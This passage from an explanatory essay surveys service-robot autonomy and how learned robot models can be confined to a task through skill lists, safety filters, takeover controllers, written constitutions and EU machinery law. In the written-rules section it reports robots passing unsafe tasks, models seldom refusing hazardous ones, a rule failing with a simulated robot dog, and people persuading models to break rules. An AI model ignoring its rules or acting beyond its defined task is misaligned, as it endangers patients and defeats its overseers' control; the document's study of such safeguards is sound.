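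Audrey Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, found 49 surgical robots that the FDA had cleared between 2015 and 2023. They rated 86 per cent at level 1 and three robots (6 per cent) at level 3, the highest level any received. Their scale has no level 0, so a robot that only copies the surgeon's hand movements counts as level 1, which makes the group look slightly more autonomous than it would on the original scale. The count doesn't measure how often surgeons use each robot.

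Bone suits autonomous cutting better than most tissue. A surgeon can scan a knee before the operation, approve a plan for shaping the bone, and clamp the leg so the plan still fits. Soft tissue stretches, bleeds and moves as the patient breathes, so the robot has to keep adjusting its movements.

Research robots have begun to perform surgical steps without human help, though outside patients. In *SRT-H*, Ji Woong Kim and colleagues (2025) reported that a robot clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders on its own. It succeeded on all eight, but with so few trials the true failure rate could be as high as 31 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The gallbladders had been removed from the animals, so the robot did not have to deal with blood flow or breathing.

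### Deliveries indoors and on the pavement

Delivery robots choose their own routes but often need people's help along the way. *The 1,000-km Challenge* (Joydeep Biswas and Manuela Veloso, 2016) describes robots that drove over 1,000 kilometres through university buildings. The robots had no arms, so they asked passers-by to press the lift buttons. This saved the cost of an arm but took up the time of people who had not agreed to help.

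Whether people mind a service robot depends on their work. In *Robots in Organizations* (2008), Bilge Mutlu and Jodi Forlizzi found that hospital staff on a ward for new mothers liked a delivery robot. Staff on busier medical wards resented the same robot for interrupting them and getting in the way, a difference that a test of its navigation would not have revealed.

When delivery robots on pavements need help, it usually comes from remote staff, and companies rarely publish how often this happens in a form that outsiders can check. Starship Technologies, whose small wheeled robots deliver food and groceries, has described them as 99 per cent autonomous. That could refer to driving time, in which case a 20-minute trip would need an average of 12 seconds of help, or to trips, in which case one in 100 would need help, possibly a great deal of it.

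The Kiwibot, an early competitor that delivered meals in Berkeley, needed far more human guidance. In 2019, the San Francisco Chronicle reported that workers in Colombia were sending each robot an instruction every five to ten seconds, which adds up to 120 to 240 instructions in a 20-minute trip. A customer could easily have mistaken either robot for a fully autonomous one.

Averages also hide the occasions when many robots need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis reached junctions where the traffic lights had gone out. The cars could treat these as four-way stops, but they sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote staff. So many requests arrived at once that replies came late, and some cars blocked the road while they waited. A hospital whose delivery robots all use one lift could have a similar problem if the lift broke down.

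A robot can also cause trouble when it doesn't need help. Emily Ackerman, a student in Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, wrote in CityLab in 2019 about crossing a busy road and finding a Starship robot stopped on the ramp up to the pavement. It did not move aside, which left her in the road as the lights changed. Waiting there was safe for the robot and its load, but to make way for her it would have had to recognise that someone else needed the ramp. Murphy and Woods asked for this kind of ability in their second law.

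### Humanoids in the home

Home humanoids can attempt many more jobs than these machines, but they do fewer of them alone. The Californian company 1X launched its humanoid NEO in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich promised in *NEO Home Robot* (2025) that it would open doors, fetch items and turn off lights from the first day. The owner can book a 1X employee to guide it remotely through a chore it does not know. 1X's order page, *NEO*, describes the robot's abilities for early owners as "basic autonomy".

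BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests that any task longer than about 30 seconds is probably too much for NEO alone. Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes an early press test in which NEO took over a minute to get a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment. It also nearly fell while closing a dishwasher, even though a person with a virtual-reality headset was controlling all of these movements.

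Sales of 1X's NEO have run well ahead of its use in homes. On 30 April, 1X (2026) announced that its factory had begun full-scale production and that it had sold its whole first year's output, more than 10,000 robots, in five days. But the robots it was making were going to its own laboratory and to internal home tests, and 1X planned to deliver to customers later in the year. In October, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Market Business News) reported that 1X was still taking pre-orders and cautioned that its delivery dates were plans, not evidence of widespread use.

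Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, sells cleaning visits by humanoid robots rather than the robots themselves. ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the service opened to selected applicants in July 2026 at $30 an hour. In CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, chief executive Alexander Koch said the robots could not walk upstairs or determine where to vacuum, so people mostly directed them while watching through the robots' cameras.

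By November, a co-founder was telling MIT Technology Review that the robot could vacuum and mop without human help, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026). The robot may have improved since the summer, or the two statements may describe different stages of the work, since a robot that vacuums by itself may still need someone to choose the room. To make beds and fold laundry, the robot copied a person's movements.

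The magazine's reporter booked two visits. On the first, the robot struggled with the front steps, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. The second went better, but the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. Tau had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings by then. It had also raised its price to $60 for a weekly visit by two robots or $100 for a single visit.

Figure, another American company, tested how well its robots did housework unaided in 30 homes they had not encountered in training. Market Business News reports that they completed 56 per cent of trials, which included tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. A version trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed 9 per cent. Even at the higher rate, the chance of finishing five chores in a row is 0.56⁵, or about 6 per cent, if each chore succeeds independently. Figure ran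 the tests itself, and a household would also want to know what happened in the other 44 per cent of trials, because a broken lamp matters much more than a half-folded towel.

### The costs of needing remote help

Under the minimal-autonomy principle, each extra ability is a drawback. But leaving an ability out of a home robot can mean letting a stranger see inside the house. The 1X employee who guides NEO sees through two wide-angle cameras at about adult eye level and, according to BGR, can also hear through the robot.

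1X limits this access. Smartmania reports that the owner has to schedule each session and then admit the employee by voice or phone, and that lights around the robot's ears change colour while someone is connected. 1X also promises to blur people and lets owners mark rooms that the robot may not enter. However, blurring people leaves other private things visible, such as letters on a table, and the robot can't clean a room that is off limits even when no employee is connected.

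Tau gives its customers less choice about data than 1X gives NEO's owners. Song (2026), in *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*, reports from Tau's website that recording is not optional and that footage with unblurred faces becomes training data, although Tau has disabled the microphones. NEO's owners can decline to share their data, though 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, describes sharing it as part of a social contract with early buyers.

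Defenders of remote operation compare it to letting a cleaner or an electrician into the house. The comparison is reasonable for the visit itself, but a human cleaner does not usually leave with a video of every room. The companies want the video because it helps them build robots that need less remote help, so early customers give up some privacy to help protect that of later customers.

More autonomy would not by itself protect owners' privacy. In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that images from test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum, including one of a woman on a toilet, had reached social media through contract workers labelling them to train software. In 2024, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that hackers had taken over Ecovacs vacuums in several American cities and shouted insults through their speakers. These robots cleaned without anyone steering them, but their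 owners' privacy still depended on the cameras, the recordings and who could get access to them.

The connection that lets people help a robot remotely can also let attackers in. In 2022, the security company Cynerio reported five flaws in the system that controls TUG hospital delivery robots. An attacker could have used them to drive the robots or look through their cameras. The manufacturer released fixes. Hospitals that need remote assistance cannot remove the connection to prevent such attacks.

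Robots that depend on a person also stop when that person's equipment fails. Tau blamed its disrupted first visit on heat that had shut down the remote operator's equipment. The robot itself was apparently fine, but it could not finish the job. The effect was milder when Vorwerk closed the online service for its Neato vacuums in 2025. Owners lost the app and its scheduling but could still start a clean by pressing a button on the robot.

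The connection matters for safety too. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, told CBS News that humanoids are heavier than they look, can fall over, and may thrash about and hit someone as they try to get up. Tau addresses this with a safety mode in which a technician makes the robot lie down on the floor. The technician can do that only while the connection works, so even a robot that a person steers all day needs to be able to lie down safely on its own. 1X says that NEO's onboard computer handles safety-critical functions without relying heavily on remote servers.

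### Care robots and the autonomy of the person

Wilson (2022) argues that giving a robot more autonomy can reduce its user's autonomy. Suppose a man recovering from a stroke takes twelve minutes to button his shirt, and a care robot could do it in three. If the designers measure success by how quickly he is dressed, the robot should step in every morning. He would then lose the practice that might let him manage without it, just as the plant operators Bainbridge described lost their skills when machines took over the routine work.

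A robot could wait, offer a hint, and help a person only if he is still stuck. This leaves him more to do, but it requires a more capable robot, one that can tell whether he is struggling or merely slow. A robot that can't tell must either help every time or wait to be asked. Waiting to be asked is simple and respects the person's wishes, but it works poorly for someone who has trouble speaking or forgets that help is available.

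In *Granny and the Robots* (2012), Amanda and Noel Sharkey worried about robots that intervene for a person's own good. Most people would want a robot to turn off a cooker that someone has left on. But the same reasoning could lead the robot to stop an old woman from climbing on a chair to reach a cupboard, although she has every right to take that risk. They listed loss of control, loss of liberty and reduced human contact among the dangers of robot care.

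Care robots can also make people more independent. Someone who cannot lift a spoon depends on a carer at every meal, and a feeding robot may let them choose when to take the next bite. In Castelfranchi's account of autonomy as a relation, the person becomes less dependent on the carer and more dependent on the robot and its manufacturer. Whether the person is better off depends partly on being able to tell the robot to stop.

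In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), Tapomayukh Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a feeding robot with people who have limited mobility. Participants did not prefer a partly autonomous version to one with low autonomy. This fits the household experiment by Yang, Patel and colleagues, in which people's preferences depended on the task and its risks.

Evidence about benefits is still patchy. A 2025 review in *Geriatric Nursing* of 41 studies of robots for older people found benefits for depression and quality of life, along with concerns about usability and safety, according to a summary by Market Business News. A companion robot may improve someone's mood without being able to help them out of a chair, so results for one kind of care robot are weak evidence about another. China is running trials of care robots in homes, communities and institutions from 2025 to 2027, including for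 dementia care and emotional companionship, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT to lift standard quality to boost service robots* (2026).

### ISO 13482 and China's proposed ethics standard

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, the main international safety standard for service robots, treats a robot's wrong decisions as a hazard in their own right. A manufacturer can comply either by making the robot's decisions more reliable or by restricting what it does so that a wrong decision causes less harm. The standard does not specify how much autonomy a robot should have for a given job.

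In June 2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* still listed the second edition as a final draft, so the 2014 edition remained current. DIN's *Robotics*, a project page from the German standards body, shows that the title has changed from "personal care robots" to "service robots". The new edition covers personal and commercial uses but excludes industrial and medical robots, including surgical robots. The draft in CEN's *Robotics* (2024) also has no requirements for robots in road traffic, so it does not cover an important part of a pavement robot's journey.

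Existing rules do not fit home humanoids well. ISO's planned standard for robots that must balance covers only industrial robots. NEO weighs 30 kilograms and walks at 1.4 metres per second, more than five times the speed limit for ISO 10218's least dangerous class of industrial robot. That limit does not apply in homes, and NEO's soft body is meant to cushion contact, but a household with a toddler has at least as much reason for caution as a factory with trained adults.

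China has proposed rules about how humanoids treat people, as well as about whether they injure them. On 2 December 2026, its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology invited comments on a plan for a mandatory ethics standard. As Global Times (2026) describes it, a humanoid would have to:

- identify itself as a robot for as long as it is switched on;
- get the user's explicit confirmation before any intimate physical contact;
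- let the user turn off its emotional mode with one touch;
- avoid encouraging the user to become emotionally dependent on it.

The privacy rules would require informed consent, encrypted storage of biometric data, deletion within set periods, and permanent erasure when the robot is scrapped. Independent en Español's *China propone una normativa para evitar que la gente se enamore* reports that science ministry guidelines from the same week also tell developers not to measure success by longer sessions or stronger attachment.

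None of this binds manufacturers yet, because the consultation, open from 3 to 9 December, was about whether to write the standard. 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, for the state news agency Xinhua, that it is one of nine standards planned for humanoids, including ones on electrical and mechanical safety. Each standard has 18 months for drafting, according to 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026), so the ethics standard would be drafted by around the middle of 2028 if work started immediately and took the full time.

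Some of the proposed limits would require more capable robots. The plan calls for automatic protection in private settings, so a robot would have to recognise that someone is undressing before it could stop recording. The rule about intimate contact would be easy to apply to a companion robot but harder to apply to one that washes patients. If washing counts as intimate, the drafters will need to decide who can give the required confirmation when a patient with advanced dementia cannot.

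### Which limits would remain if the robots improved?

Many of the limits on service robots exist only because the technology is immature. Tau would like its robots to climb stairs, and it hopes to phase out its technicians around 2028 or 2029. It also has a financial reason to phase them out. Each robot costs $50,000 to make, and at the original price of $30 an hour, Tau would need almost 1,700 paid hours to recover that, even before paying anyone to watch the robot. Other experts told CBS News that effective, reliable housework is at least five or ten years away, so Tau's date may be optimistic.

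Other limits would make sense even for a perfect robot. A homeowner may want the bedroom left alone however well the robot cleans, and a hospital would still want a badge check before a drawer of opioids opens. China's limits on emotional companionship would become more important as robots improved, because people more easily become dependent on a more charming robot.

It is often hard for outsiders to tell whether deliberate restriction or immature technology limits a robot's autonomy. Smartmania reports that 1X will block NEO from cooking at first. This restriction is deliberate, but the likely reason for it is that the company cannot yet trust NEO with a hot pan. In surgery, robots do not operate on soft tissue on their own because the technology is immature, but the law and doctors' duties would still be obstacles to a robot that could.

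How long a limit lasts also depends on who can remove it. The owner can change which rooms NEO may enter, but 1X controls whether it may cook. Jang and colleagues promise new abilities with every software update, so a robot that could not use the stove when it was bought may later be able to, without any change to its body.

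## Can a general-purpose robot be confined to one task?

Developers used to write a separate program for each of a robot's jobs, but they increasingly use one learned model to control it, so a software update can add abilities. A general-purpose robot combines such a model with hardware that can attempt many tasks. This makes the minimal-autonomy principle harder to apply. Engineers can leave an ability out of a single-purpose machine, but they don't add a learned model's abilities one at a time, so they have to restrict the robot after training it.

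Suppose the hospital replaces its medicine cabinet with a general-purpose robot that has two arms on a wheeled base, and wants it to do only what the cabinet did. The robot can probably also strip a bed, open a window or bring a patient a glass of water. Even the water could harm a patient who is waiting for an operation and not allowed to drink.

### From pictures and words to movement

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into robot movements. An early example is RT-2, which Brohan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2023. They started with a model that had learned from the web to answer questions about pictures. They then wrote each robot movement as a short string of numbers and trained the model to produce these strings the way it produced words. Seven of the numbers set how far the robot's hand moved and turned in each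 direction and how far its gripper opened. The robot made the movement, took a new picture and repeated the cycle, up to a few times a second.

Each RT-2 command consists of seven numbers, and each number can take 256 values, which gives 256⁷, or about 70 quadrillion, possible commands at every step. Engineers can read a welding arm's program to see which movement comes next, but no one chose which command RT-2 should give for each picture. No part of the model corresponds to a single skill that an engineer could delete.

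RT-2 could follow some instructions that its robot training had not covered, such as putting an object on a particular number or picking out a rock to use as an improvised hammer. Brohan and colleagues pointed out that the web data had not taught the robot any new motions. It applied familiar motions, such as picking things up, to new objects and for new purposes. That alone makes the hospital's robot hard to confine, because a robot that can pick up a box of medicine can also pick up a used syringe.

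### How reliable are these models?

Developers were still releasing new models in late 2026. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists Google's 17 November announcement of Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google presented as a faster model for general-purpose robotics. *APT* (2026), a paper on training such models, cites an April paper whose title describes π0.7 as having "emergent capabilities", meaning abilities the model was not specifically trained for.

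Reliability data are scarcer than announcements, and most come from the companies themselves. Market Business News reported that Figure's robots completed 56 per cent of housework trials in unfamiliar homes. In the earlier *AutoRT* study, Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) sent robots around four office buildings for seven months to collect training data. The robots succeeded in 4.7 per cent of 936 attempts when the RT-2 model controlled them, and in 82 per cent of attempts when people steered them remotely. The tasks and robots differed too much from Figure's for a direct comparison, but reliability has probably improved.

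Models get better at a particular job when developers train them further on it. In November 2025, the start-up Physical Intelligence reported that this kind of practice roughly halved its model's failure rate on some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding laundry. A hospital could have its robot practise deliveries in the same way. The robot might become very good at deliveries, but it would not necessarily lose its other abilities.

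Good results can also depend on familiar conditions. *LIBERO-Plus*, a set of simulated tests first released in 2025, changes details such as the camera angle and the robot's starting position. Modest changes reduced success rates from about 95 per cent to below 30. Changing the wording of the instruction often made little difference, because some models largely ignored it and performed the task that usually went with the scene in training. Newer models may follow instructions better, and *APT* describes a training method intended to help with unfamiliar instructions. Still, if a robot largely ignores an instruction to pick up the blue box, telling it not to touch the red one will not restrict it much.

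Confining a robot to its task is more important when the robot is unreliable. It is likely to perform worse on other jobs, since nobody will have tested it on them.

### Lists of permitted skills

The simplest way to restrict a robot is to list the skills it may use. After the robot selects a skill and before it acts, an ordinary program checks the list and blocks the skill if it is not there. The program can block unlisted skills with near certainty because it only has to compare each request with a few stored entries.

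However, a short list can allow many instructions. In AutoRT, the instructions for RT-2 came in seven forms, such as "pick x", "open x" and "move x near y". In a ward with 30 movable objects and five places to put them, the five forms that specify only an object would give 5 × 30 = 150 instructions. Moving one object near another would add 30 × 29 = 870, and moving an object from one place to another would add 30 × 5 × 4 = 600. The total is 1,620, although many of these instructions make no sense. One more object, such as a scalpel left on a table, would raise the total by 85 without any change to the list.

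The hospital could list complete instructions, such as "put the sealed medicine box in the ward's tray". This rules out the scalpel, as long as the robot can tell a medicine box from everything else. But the list controls only which skill starts. If a learned model carries out the skill, the robot might still knock over a drip stand on the way to the tray.

Hardware can enforce a stricter list. If the hospital replaced the robot's hands with a fork that fits only its medicine boxes, no instruction or software fault could make the robot pick up a scalpel. Factories do something similar when they give an industrial arm a single tool. But the hospital would have paid for two general-purpose arms and given up most of their uses.

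### Limits on space, speed and force

Physical limits work regardless of which actions the model selects. Ahn and colleagues gave each of their robots a region to stay within and a physical emergency stop, and every robot paused if the force on its joints exceeded a threshold. Staff removed dangerous objects from the rooms in advance. Unless a barrier surrounded the robots, at least one person had to keep all of them in sight. One person usually supervised three to five mobile robots, or up to eight that stayed in one place.

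In a factory, limits like these would be safety functions kept separate from the planning software, and the same arrangement suits a learned model. Making the model itself responsible for safety would be much harder. Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the main standards for certifying safety functions call for behaviour that engineers can define, trace and repeat, and that the tools for checking learned systems are still immature.

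Physical limits fall short because they are unrelated to the robot's task. A hospital robot can obey limits on where it goes, how fast it moves and how hard it presses, and still give a patient someone else's medicine.

### A simple controller that takes over

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha proposed running two controllers side by side. A complex controller does the work, and a simple one that engineers can verify thoroughly takes over before the complex one can cause an accident. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler backup based on the older 747's controller.

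The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still recover. Suppose the hospital's robot must not enter an operating theatre. It is moving towards the door at 1 metre per second, can speed up or brake at 1 metre per second squared, and checks its position every tenth of a second. Before the next check, the learned model could accelerate the robot to 1.1 metres per second, moving it 0.105 metres closer to the door. The simple controller would then need another 1.1² / 2 = 0.605 metres to stop it. The simple controller must therefore take over if the door is less than about 0.71 metres away.

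This calculation assumes that the model will give the worst possible command, so it holds for any model, including one that nobody understands. But it depends on correct figures for position, speed and braking, and on the robot having a safe action available. Stopping may be unsafe even for a wheeled robot, for example if it is holding a cup of hot tea over someone's lap.

### Mathematical safety filters

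A takeover interrupts the robot's work, while a safety filter changes a command only as much as it must. One common type uses a control barrier function, a measure h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. Here, h could be the robot's distance from the theatre door. The filter permits a command only if

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The robot may approach quickly when it is far away, but must slow down as h gets smaller, and may not move any closer once h reaches zero. If it is heading straight for the door, the rule becomes

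speed ≤ α × distance

With α at 0.5 per second, the robot may travel at up to 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres from the door, but only 0.1 metres per second at 20 centimetres. If the model commands 0.8 metres per second at a distance of 1 metre, the filter substitutes 0.5, the nearest speed it permits. The robot can otherwise continue its delivery.

*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2017) sets out conditions under which a robot that starts in a safe state will remain in one. The proof requires an accurate description of how the robot responds to commands, and the robot must be able to slow down as fast as the filter requires. A position error of 30 centimetres would let the robot cross the threshold unless the engineer had moved the boundary back by at least that much.

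The more fundamental difficulty is writing down h. No one has a formula for how close a robot is to doing something other than delivering medicines, though its distance from a door and the force on its wrist are easy to measure.

Some researchers use learned models to recognise hazards that are hard to express as formulas. *WAtcher* (2026) describes a system that uses a predictive model to detect unsafe movements in advance. It cites ContactGuard, which monitors a movement before the robot touches anything. Other researchers address safety during training. *SafeVLA* (2025) describes a model trained to complete tasks while keeping its average penalty for safety violations below a limit. In simulation, that penalty was about 84 per cent lower than with the best earlier method. These approaches can cover many more situations than a formula, but they make failures less frequent without ruling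 them out.

### Written rules

Developers also give robots written rules, because ordinary language can describe tasks that a formula cannot. The best-known set is AutoRT's "robot constitution". Ahn and colleagues adapted its three basic rules from Asimov, but dropped the duty to prevent harm through inaction. Their robots could do little about most harms, and they did not want to bias the robots towards inaction. They also ranked self-protection above obedience, since people might ask for something that would damage the robot. Further rules kept the robots away from living things, sharp objects and electrical equipment, and barred them from lifting anything heavier than a book or trying jobs that need two arms.

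One model described the camera image in text, and a language model proposed tasks. The language model then checked each written proposal against the rules in the constitution and either chose a way to carry it out or rejected it. A human operator, a simple scripted program or RT-2 then moved the arm. The constitution could therefore stop the robot from attempting to pick up a knife, but it did not affect how RT-2 moved the arm once a permitted task had started.

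In a sample of 64 scenes, the language model proposed 259 tasks, of which 31 were unsafe or beyond the robot's abilities. The check caught 17 of the 31, or 55 per cent. It also rejected 28 of the 228 acceptable tasks. The other 14 unsuitable tasks, about 6.5 per cent of those that passed the check, all came up when a person was due to steer the robot, and the operators refused them. Without operators, a robot given 40 tasks a day that had passed the check would receive two or three unsuitable ones.

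Ahn and colleagues also set up five scenes with things the robot should leave alone, including people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals. They compared three prompts for proposing tasks and then checked the proposals against the constitution.

| Prompt used to propose tasks | Unsuitable tasks proposed | Unsuitable tasks left after the check | Acceptable tasks left after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
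| Encouraged unsafe tasks | 36 of 49 | 2 | 13 |
| Contained no rules | 41 of 50 | 6 | 8 |
| Contained the constitution | 15 of 50 | 5 | 25 |

The final check worked much better when it used the constitution. Without it, the check caught only 4 of the 36 unsuitable tasks in the first row. Ahn and colleagues concluded that using the constitution at both stages worked best. That left the largest number of acceptable tasks, but more unsuitable ones got through than when the first prompt encouraged unsuitable proposals. One likely reason is that a proposal to poke someone with a pen is easier to recognise as unsafe than a subtler mistake. With about 50 tasks in each row, the difference may also be due to chance.

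Those results come from language models of 2023, and later ones are much more capable. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) tested a larger range of situations, generated from real scenes and hospital injury reports. It compared models' and people's judgements of what a robot should do. With the best constitution, which software wrote and then amended, they agreed in 84.3 per cent of cases. That was more than with no constitution or with human-written rules, but they still disagreed in roughly one case in six.

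Without good rules, the results can be far worse. The 2025 version of *SafeAgentBench* gives language models 750 simulated household tasks, many of them hazardous. The most cautious system refused only 10 per cent of the hazardous tasks described in detail. Even a clear rule may fail, as it sometimes did with Palisade Research's simulated robot dog.

These tests mostly measure whether a model recognises danger, not whether it keeps to its job. Bringing a patient a glass of water would pass most checks for harm, and a model trained to be helpful may well do it. The hospital would need to test its own rule, "deliver medicines and do nothing else", with the requests that patients and visitors actually make. People can also persuade a model to break its rules, so results from ordinary use will overstate how much protection written rules give against someone who intends harm.

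Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that a prompt cannot guarantee obedience and that some human supervision remained necessary. This seems right for any rule that only a learned model enforces. The hospital can be nearly certain that its robot will stay out of the operating theatre, because a simple program can measure the robot's distance from the door. Whether the robot will stick to medicines is much less certain, because judging that requires a kind of understanding that only people and learned models have.

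### The European rule on tasks

European law will soon require manufacturers to keep some robots to their task. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French occupational-safety organisation, explains that the regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. The key provision is section 1.2.1 of Annex III. It applies to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy, and makes three demands of their control systems:

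- They must not cause the machine to perform "actions beyond its defined task and movement space".
- They must allow the recording of data on safety-related decisions by software that performs safety functions, and the data must be kept for a year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it remains safe.

The first demand is close to the minimal-autonomy principle, but it restricts the machine's actions rather than its capabilities. A robot that could strip a bed would comply as long as it never did so outside its defined task. The manufacturer could use any of the methods above, because the European Union does not specify how to meet the requirement.

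The manufacturer also defines the task, and section 1.2.1 sets no limit on how broad it may be. A company could define its robot's task as "carrying, cleaning and tidying in hospitals" and so permit nearly everything the hospital wanted to prevent. But it would have to assess the risks of all that work and of any reasonably foreseeable misuse, which gives it a reason to define the task more narrowly. The regulation defines most machinery as parts joined together "for a specific application", which describes a welding arm better than a humanoid. A machine that cannot yet perform any specific application counts as partly completed, but one that lacks only the software for an application its manufacturer foresaw already counts as machinery.

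The recording requirement covers only the decisions of safety software, such as why a robot did or did not slow down near a person, and not why it brought a glass of water. The data serve only to show an authority, on request, that the machine complies, so the clause gives an injured patient no right to see them. A separate rule requires manufacturers to enable logging of interventions and new versions of safety software for five years after each upload.

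The third demand resembles corrigibility, but the regulation does not specify who must be able to make the correction or how quickly. Another rule forbids any change to settings or rules, by the machine or its operator, that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. A robot may therefore learn a better way to hold a box, as long as it does not learn to ignore its speed limit.

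All these requirements are mandatory, but if the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible. A manufacturer's argument that nobody can yet guarantee that a learned model will keep to its task would be weak if a list of permitted skills or a different gripper could have kept the robot to that task.

Independent bodies will have to check some learning systems before sale. A European Parliament summary lists six categories of machinery that require outside assessment, two of which involve self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform safety functions. A robot would seem to fall outside both categories if its learned model only plans its work and conventional safety functions limit its speed and force. This gives manufacturers a financial as well as a technical reason to keep learned models separate from safety functions.

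The regulation may not cover every general-purpose robot. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, notes that the law excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules on electrical or radio equipment. A robot vacuum fits this description. It is less clear whether a humanoid that does housework counts as a household appliance, and the answer could decide whether the rule on tasks applies in the home.

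### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Machines that contain AI also came under the EU's AI Act of 2024, so manufacturers faced two overlapping sets of requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the machinery regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

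The additions must reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, human oversight, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents. EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise the obligations, not eliminate them. How well this works will depend on what the Commission writes. From January 2027, manufacturers may have to comply with the machinery regulation for about a year and a half before the additions apply. In the meantime, they can use technical standards written for the AI Act, once these exist, to help show that they comply.

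The Omnibus leaves section 1.2.1 unchanged, so the rule on tasks takes effect on schedule. But it defines more narrowly when AI performs a safety function under the AI Act. The provider must intend the system to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system that serves only automation or convenience does not count, even inside a regulated product. A camera system that detects people would therefore qualify. A model that plans how to carry a tray probably would not, even though it moves the arm that could hit someone.

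### What counts as "self-evolving"?

The rule on tasks applies only to machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which the regulation does not define. On a narrow reading, the term covers only machines that keep learning after sale. On a broad reading, it also covers machines whose developers finished training the model before sale. Many general-purpose robots run on models that do not change between updates, so on the narrow reading, the robots with the widest range of abilities may fall outside the one European rule written to keep machines to their task.

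Intertek (2025) supports the broad reading. It acknowledges that most AI systems stop learning once in use, but argues that the regulation concerns what a system can do as well as when it learns. Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* adds that a fixed model may qualify if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek sells product testing and would gain customers if more machines needed assessment, which is a reason to examine its argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

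The regulation's wording gives some support to the narrow reading. Manufacturers must assess hazards that they can foresee as an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour, which suggests behaviour that changes during the machine's life. *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, by the agricultural machinery trade association CEMA, similarly describes the assessment as dealing with how the machine behaves after it goes on the market. The machinery regulation also has no equivalent to the AI Act's definition of an AI system as one that "may" adapt after deployment, which explicitly leaves room for systems that do not.

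The purpose of the rule favours the broad reading, because people need protection from a robot that acts outside its task whether it learned to do so before or after the sale. Mahler thinks legislators chose words such as "autonomy" and "self-evolving" to cover AI without tying the law to a fixed definition, partly because they wrote it before the AI Act. But he also describes the law as setting limits on self-learning, giving the example of a robot that gets better at avoiding obstacles with experience.

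Official guidance may not settle the question quickly. IBF Solutions, a machine safety company, reported in 2026 that the Commission's guide to the regulation existed only as draft chapters, which could still change. Until there is clear guidance or a court ruling, a cautious manufacturer would assume that the rule applies. This should not add much work for a manufacturer that has already defined its robot's task and added ways to enforce it.

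Updates are a particular problem for the narrow reading. Suppose a company collects recordings from all its robots, trains a new model on them each month and sends it out as an update. No individual robot learns anything, but the robot on the ward may behave very differently in June than it did in January. These planned updates would not count as "substantial modification" under the regulation, because that category covers only changes the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. Each version would still have to meet the general safety requirements, but on the narrow reading, nothing in section 1.2.1 would stop the June version from bringing patients water, even if the January version had only delivered medicines.

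## How does a designer decide how much autonomy to give?

European law requires some robots to keep to a defined task, but manufacturers must still define the task and decide which abilities it calls for. Researchers have published several methods for this, some starting from the task and others from the people who will supervise the robot. These methods sometimes give different answers for a machine like the hospital's delivery robot.

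### Starting from the task

Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014), in *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*, propose that designers first ask what task the robot will do and where, which parts of the task it should do, and how well it can do them. The designer then places the robot on a ten-point scale from manual control to full autonomy, according to whether the person, the robot or both do the sensing, planning and acting. Finally, the designer considers how that level will affect people, including whether they will accept the robot, trust it and understand what it is doing.

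The task properties that matter most at the start are criticality, or how much harm a mistake would do, and the environment. A robot that copes with an empty corridor may not cope with a crowded one. Parts of the same task can also differ greatly in criticality. When a hospital robot delivers medicines, a wrong turn wastes a few minutes, but a drawer that opens for the wrong person could lead to a death. So the hospital can let the robot choose its turns and have nurses open the drawers with their badges.

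The scale is less useful than the questions because a robot can operate at more than one level during a single trip, as with Sheridan and Verplank's levels. While a person names the destination and the robot does everything else, it is at the eighth level, executive control. When it meets an obstacle and asks the desk for a new plan, it drops to the seventh, shared control with robot initiative. Beer and colleagues say in a longer version of the framework that researchers still need to identify the right trade-offs in allocating tasks to people or robots, and their guidelines list what a designer should consider without specifying how much autonomy to give.

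### Checking the effect on staff

Parasuraman and colleagues start with the work too, but judge a design mainly by what it does to the people around it. The designer picks a provisional level of automation for each of the four stages, from acquiring information to acting, and checks it against four primary criteria:

- mental workload;
- situation awareness;
- complacency, or failing to check a machine because it is usually right;
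- loss of skill.

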